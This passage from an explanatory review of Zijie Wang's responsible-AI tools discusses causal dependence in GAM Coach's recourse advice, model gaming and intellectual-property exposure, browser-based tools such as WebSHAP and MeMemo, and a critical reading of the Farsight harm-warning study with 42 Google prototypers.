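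Budde and colleagues also gave their applicants a made-up race that affected only which features they could change. This alone made the advice harder to follow and less plausible for one group than for the other. A lender that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed the gap. The preferences in these simulations were invented, so the size of any gap among real applicants is unknown.

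### When one change causes another

GAM Coach treats features as independent, so its plans don't account for how changing one feature in real life may change another. The model's terms for pairs of features don't capture this either, because they describe only how two features jointly affect the prediction.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how badly this can go with a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. (Their co-author is Collin Wang, not Zijie Wang.) An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 too small. If the two features were independent, earning 0.5 more would be enough. But suppose that spending goes up by α for every extra unit of income. A raise of δ then widens the gap by only δ − αδ, and the applicant needs

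δ ≥ 0.5 / (1 − α)

If people spend half of any extra income, α is 0.5 and they need a raise of 1, twice what the simple method recommends. If they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

Dependence between features can also work in the applicant's favor. Wang and colleagues note that credit utilization is likely to affect a person's FICO score, a widely used American credit rating. If paying down a credit card also raises the score, a plan that lists both as separate changes overstates the work. They leave causal links between features to future work.

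Circumstances can also change between applications. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to retaking an exam after a different amount of sleep, because things nobody recorded the first time may have changed. A receipt would have to specify what happens in such cases. If Eve lowers the mortgage amount she requests, but her income has dropped in the meantime, it isn't obvious whether the bank still owes her the loan.

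Even with a better causal model, applicants would still need to be asked what they can do. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) argues for causal methods that account for how long each change takes, but also holds that how hard a change is remains subjective and that causal reasoning does not solve this problem. Beretta's own tool, Feature Space Navigator, has people edit their features directly, using their own knowledge of which combinations are realistic. Someone who knows that a raise would mean higher commuting costs can enter both. An applicant could do much the same with GAM Coach's sliders, although its automatic plans would still ignore the link between the raise and the commuting costs.

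### Can a tool be too transparent?

Wang and colleagues warn that showing applicants so much could let them game the model, for example by opening credit cards that improve their score without making them more likely to repay. They also object that it exposes the bank's model, which may be valuable intellectual property.

They accept both concerns and say that nobody yet knows the right amount of transparency. They reply that a bank would have a reason to build a better model if it expected applicants to examine it. In the meantime, the bank could remove some of the tool's functions or block plans that change easily gamed features.

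The reply does little to protect the bank's intellectual property. In a GAM without pair terms, an applicant can trace a feature's entire curve by moving its slider and leaving the others alone. Removing the sliders wouldn't protect the model either while it runs in the applicant's browser, because a technically skilled user could copy the lookup tables. To keep its model secret, a bank would have to run it on its own server and limit the number of queries, which would give applicants less freedom to explore.

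Later research supports blocking certain features to prevent gaming, and suggests that doing so also benefits applicants. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active, many of them may use software that posts trivial updates every day. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and people who followed the advice get rejected again. A master's degree in software engineering would probably remain a sign of skill, because studying for it makes people better at the job. The researchers therefore recommend advising applicants to change only things that cause the outcome the model is meant to predict.

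*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies the same cycle of advice, response and retraining in lending. In experiments on partly synthetic and real credit data, models trained to account for these causal responses gave people less incentive to manipulate features that have no effect on whether they repay. But a bank needs to know which features those are, and it can't determine that from the data used to train an ordinary credit model alone.

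Wang's receipt would protect applicants if the bank retrained or replaced its model, provided the bank still had to honor the receipt. The bank would then bear the cost of bad advice, because it would have to lend to people who had followed its plan without becoming any more likely to repay.

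## Access: browser-based tools and Farsight's warnings during prompt writing

Few rejected loan applicants would install special software just to find out what they could change, so GAM Coach and most of Wang's other tools run in an ordinary web browser. Anyone can read and reuse their code. Wang uses "democratizing" to mean more than free access. In his dissertation, he describes the aim as building human-centered practices into AI practitioners' existing workflows. In his 2024 talk, he lists places to do this, including Jupyter notebooks, the code editor VS Code, and GPT Playground, a web page for trying out prompts.

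### What runs in the browser

Many AI services run their models on a company's server, so users have to send their data there. Wang's tools do much of this work on the user's own computer, so private data can stay there. GAM Changer recalculates a model's predictions after each edit using WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled code quickly. Wang and colleagues report that, in Firefox on a MacBook, it works in real time with samples of up to about 5,000 people. WizMap draws millions of points using WebGL, which gives a web page access to the computer's graphics chip.

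Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. *NOVA* (2022), by Wang and three colleagues, describes a method for turning a web tool into a notebook widget, using GAM Changer as an example. GAM Changer shows only one feature at a time, but notebook users can open several copies of the widget to compare features.

*WebSHAP* (Wang and Chau, 2023) brought explanations of black-box models to the browser. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to divide credit for a prediction among the model's input features. For example, if a lender's model used only income and debt, WebSHAP would replace one or both of an applicant's values with typical ones and record the prediction each time.

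| Values taken from the applicant | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Debt only | 35% |
| Both | 40% |

The applicant's income adds 10 points if it goes in first and 5 if it goes in after debt, so its Shapley value is the average, +7.5. By the same reasoning, debt's value is −17.5. Together they account for the full drop from 50% to 40%.

With M features there are 2^M combinations, or 65,536 for the 16 features in the paper's loan example. WebSHAP therefore uses Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's predictions. A combination with s of the applicant's real values gets the weight

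(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With 16 features, a combination with one real value counts 3,432 times as much as one with eight. When a model has more than 30 features, WebSHAP skips most combinations and gives priority to those with large weights. WebGL speeds up the matrix arithmetic, cutting one large multiplication from 18 seconds to 0.6.

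WebSHAP is still slower than the standard Python version, mainly because the loan model runs more slowly in a browser. Wang and Chau acknowledge that explanations of this kind can be inaccurate and unstable. A GAM avoids this problem because its contributions are part of the model. WebSHAP keeps the applicant's finances on the applicant's device, but the bank has to send its model there, which exposes the model in the same way as GAM Coach does.

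*MeMemo* (Wang and Chau, 2024) similarly uses the browser for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. MeMemo stores the documents' embeddings in the browser and links each one to its near neighbors in a layered graph. A search crosses the sparse top layer in a few large steps, then moves down through denser layers to the closest matches, so it doesn't have to check every document. Memory was the main obstacle, because some browsers allow a page only 256 MB, enough for about 83,000 embeddings of 384 numbers each. MeMemo therefore keeps the embeddings on disk and loads a group of neighbors whenever it needs one of them.

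Adding a million embeddings took about 94 minutes on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, though searching them afterwards was immediate. One person can build the collection and share it as a file so that others don't have to wait. The documents stay private only if the language model also runs locally. The paper's demonstration can also send prompts to GPT-4, and those prompts include the retrieved documents.

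*Wordflow* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) presents a text editor for people who aren't AI experts. It offers the same choice between a remote model and a small one, such as Llama 2, that runs in the browser. In one of the paper's two hypothetical scenarios, a software developer chooses the local model because his employer forbids sending work material to outside services. Users can save a prompt such as "Improve the flow of the following text", run it on a paragraph with one click, and accept or reject each change. They can also share prompts and copy other people's. Shared prompts, however, go to an Amazon server. The researchers planned to use public usage data to learn whether sharing prompts helps people write better ones.

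### What the usage counts show

CNN Explainer has the largest reported audience of the tools. Georgia Tech reported more than 436,000 visitors between July 2020 and April 2025, about 250 a day. In August 2024, Wang reported more than 360,000 "novices", in wording that also covers WizMap. Visitor counts don't show how many people were beginners or how much of the tool they used. Its use in courses at Carnegie Mellon, Duke and the University of Tokyo is better evidence that teachers find CNN Explainer useful.

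The dissertation also reports over two million data requests for DiffusionDB. One researcher's program can make thousands of requests, so the count is a poor measure of how many people have used the data.

### How Farsight warns a prompt writer

People went to CNN Explainer to learn, but warnings about harm are harder to deliver because the people who need them may not be looking for them. Wang told Georgia Tech that workshops and videos exist, but "most people lack the incentive and time to use them." His answer was *Farsight*, an in situ tool, meaning it appears inside software a person is already using. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed it for AI prototypers, who are people of any level of expertise building an early AI application by writing prompts for a language model.

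The team began with a co-design study of 10 Google employees who wrote prompts at work. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the other six did. Participants rated 15 design ideas on a five-point scale. They preferred being able to edit generated use cases (4.2) to an animated assistant like Microsoft's Clippy (2.8). A risk symbol and a list of related incidents, which became the first things a Farsight user sees, scored 3.3 each.

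Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight compares its embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. It uses cosine similarity,

p · r / (‖p‖ ‖r‖)

where p is the prompt's embedding and r is a report's. The result is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. Farsight treats a report as irrelevant below 0.69, remotely relevant from 0.69 to 0.75, and moderately relevant above that. (The paper calls these figures distances, but the labels only make sense if higher means more similar.) A small symbol above the prompt counts the remotely relevant reports in orange and the moderately relevant ones in red, and becomes more eye-catching as the alert level rises.

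The paper's appendix explains the two cutoffs. The team took 1,000 random prompts from inside Google and found each one's highest similarity to any report. This score was below 0.69 for 20% of the prompts and below 0.75 for 70%. About four in five ordinary Google prompts would therefore match at least one report, and three in ten would get a red alert, whether or not they were dangerous. The cutoffs show how a prompt compares with other prompts, and the paper doesn't test whether prompts with a red alert lead to more harm.

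Similarity to past incidents can also mislead. A prompt for an app that helps victims of deepfakes would probably resemble reports about deepfakes and set off a warning. An application that could cause a new kind of harm, or one that journalists have ignored, might get no warning. *RiskLens* (2026) examines whether explicit attributes of a product, such as how it works and who uses it, can help rank past incidents. This might prevent the misleading warning in the deepfake case, but a new kind of harm would still have no past incident to match.

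Clicking Farsight's symbol opens a sidebar with up to 30 related headlines and a set of possible uses, each with one possible harm. A language model generates the uses and harms from the prompt and sorts the uses into intended, high-stakes and misuse. For a prompt that classifies text as toxic, the possible uses include online moderators finding toxic posts, police identifying potential terrorists, and hate groups finding recruits.

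A further click opens the Harm Envisioner. The user first corrects a generated summary of the prompt, and this summary becomes the root of a tree. Clicking the root produces six uses by default, clicking a use produces five stakeholders (the people or groups it could affect), and clicking a stakeholder produces a harm. At least two of the five stakeholders are affected only indirectly, such as friends and family of a scammer's victim. Users can edit or delete any box, regenerate everything below it, rate a harm's severity, and export the result. They can also add their own harms in empty boxes, which show changing hints such as "increased labor?"

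Farsight compares embeddings in the browser, but it gets them and all its generated text from an outside language model. Farsight's users therefore don't get the privacy that WebSHAP offers. This matters less for someone writing prompts in an online tool, because those prompts already go to an outside company.

### The experiment with 42 prototypers

The team then tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first had 10 minutes to list, on their own, the harms that an AI email summarizer might cause. Next, they had up to 25 minutes to list harms from a toxicity classifier with one of three aids. The aids were Farsight, Farsight Lite, which left out the tree, and a written guide that combined a Microsoft worksheet with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, participants had another 10 minutes to list harms from an article summarizer on their own.

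Seven people were randomly assigned to each of six conditions, subject to their availability. In two conditions, participants used Farsight or Farsight Lite and stopped after the third task. In the other four, they then used a second aid on a math tutor, so each person tried the guide and one version of Farsight, in either order. Fourteen people started with each aid.

On average, participants who started with Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on their own afterwards than before. Those who started with Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more, and those who started with the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Both increases were statistically significant. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly in any group.

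However, these tests compare each group's change with zero, not with another group's change, so a significant gain in only one group doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. The gap of about two and a half harms is large, so a direct comparison might well have favored Farsight, but the paper doesn't report one. Practice or an easier final task is less likely to explain the gains, because the guide group did the same tasks and didn't improve. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people out, and three participants listed fewer harms after using it, so fatigue from the guide may explain part of the gap.

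The results don't suggest that the tree helps people list more harms on their own, since the version without it had the larger gain. The paper's later remark that Farsight beats Farsight Lite "across all measures" doesn't fit these numbers. The tree may have changed what people thought about, since more participants considered indirectly affected people and harms that follow from other harms after using the full version. With 14 people per group, though, such differences could be due to chance.

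Longer lists are useful only if the extra harms are worth considering. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated the harms' likelihood and severity. Three of them rated each harm, without knowing which aid the participant had used. Their agreement was poor, with an average weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations, the three raters scored its likelihood 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality, so the finding that quality stayed the same is much weaker than the finding about the number of harms.

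The 28 people who tried two aids listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This is unsurprising, since the count included harms that Farsight generated and participants only had to select. They rated both versions significantly easier to use than the guide, and the full version significantly more helpful. All of them were judging their own employer's tool, and the study can't show how well it would work for teachers or writers with no background in technology.

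The interviews suggest that before using an aid, most participants first considered technical failures, such as a wrong summary, and that afterwards many first considered who would use the feature and for what. After seeing Farsight suggest that both moderators and hate groups might use the toxicity classifier, one participant realized that moderators could receive death threats from people whose posts they removed. Some suggestions seemed far-fetched, such as scammers using a math tutor to explain investment schemes, though a few participants found even those helpful. The suggestions came from PaLM 2, a now outdated Google model, so a current model would probably give better ones. Participants liked the incident reports least, partly because some were too generic. The alert symbol relies on the same matching as these reports, so its counts may include many that a user would dismiss.

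### From listing harms to acting on them

Farsight does not tell people what to do about the harms it lists, and several participants complained. One felt anxious about possible misuse and said, "I feel like I can't do much about it." Another argued that people have an "empathy quota" and that worrying about these harms might use up effort that would do more good elsewhere. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff begin to ignore alarms because most require no action. The cutoffs make this risk worse, since most ordinary prompts would match some report.

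Some participants suggested remedies. For the toxicity classifier, they proposed letting people appeal when a platform removes their posts, having a person review each removal, and adding more varied examples to the prompt. One would reconsider whether to build the feature at all. After the study, the team added links to safety resources when users export their harms. But the team didn't follow up with participants at work, so nobody knows whether any of them changed a real product or still thought about harms a month later.

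Many prototypers also have little reason to start using responsible AI tools. One engineer in the co-design study admitted to using compliance tools only when required. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) addresses this by using memorable stories to engage practitioners who aren't already advocates of responsible AI.

Farsight's public version seems to have reached very few people. It includes a Chrome extension that adds the tool to Google AI Studio, a website for writing and testing prompts. The extension's Chrome Web Store page listed 13 users in May 2026 and seven in August. These figures exclude the Python package for notebooks and any use inside Google. Still, people have to find and install an extension, which is the kind of barrier an in situ tool is supposed to remove. Wang and colleagues suggest that the makers of AI development tools build in warnings like Farsight's,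 and the low numbers are a good reason to do so.

The person writing the prompt may also lack the authority to act on a warning. In *AI LEGO* (2025), a technical developer drafts a plan for the system, and the wider team then looks for harms in it stage by stage. Each study participant worked on scenarios adapted from real incidents, using two versions of the tool and a Google Doc with a harm modeling table.

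Other researchers have designed warnings for people who use finished products. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that alerts chatbot users to overconfidence, flattery or manipulative language in replies as they read them. In a field study, 45 people used the tool during their everyday use of chatbots. A similar study of Farsight could show whether prototypers keep reading its warnings when no researcher is watching.
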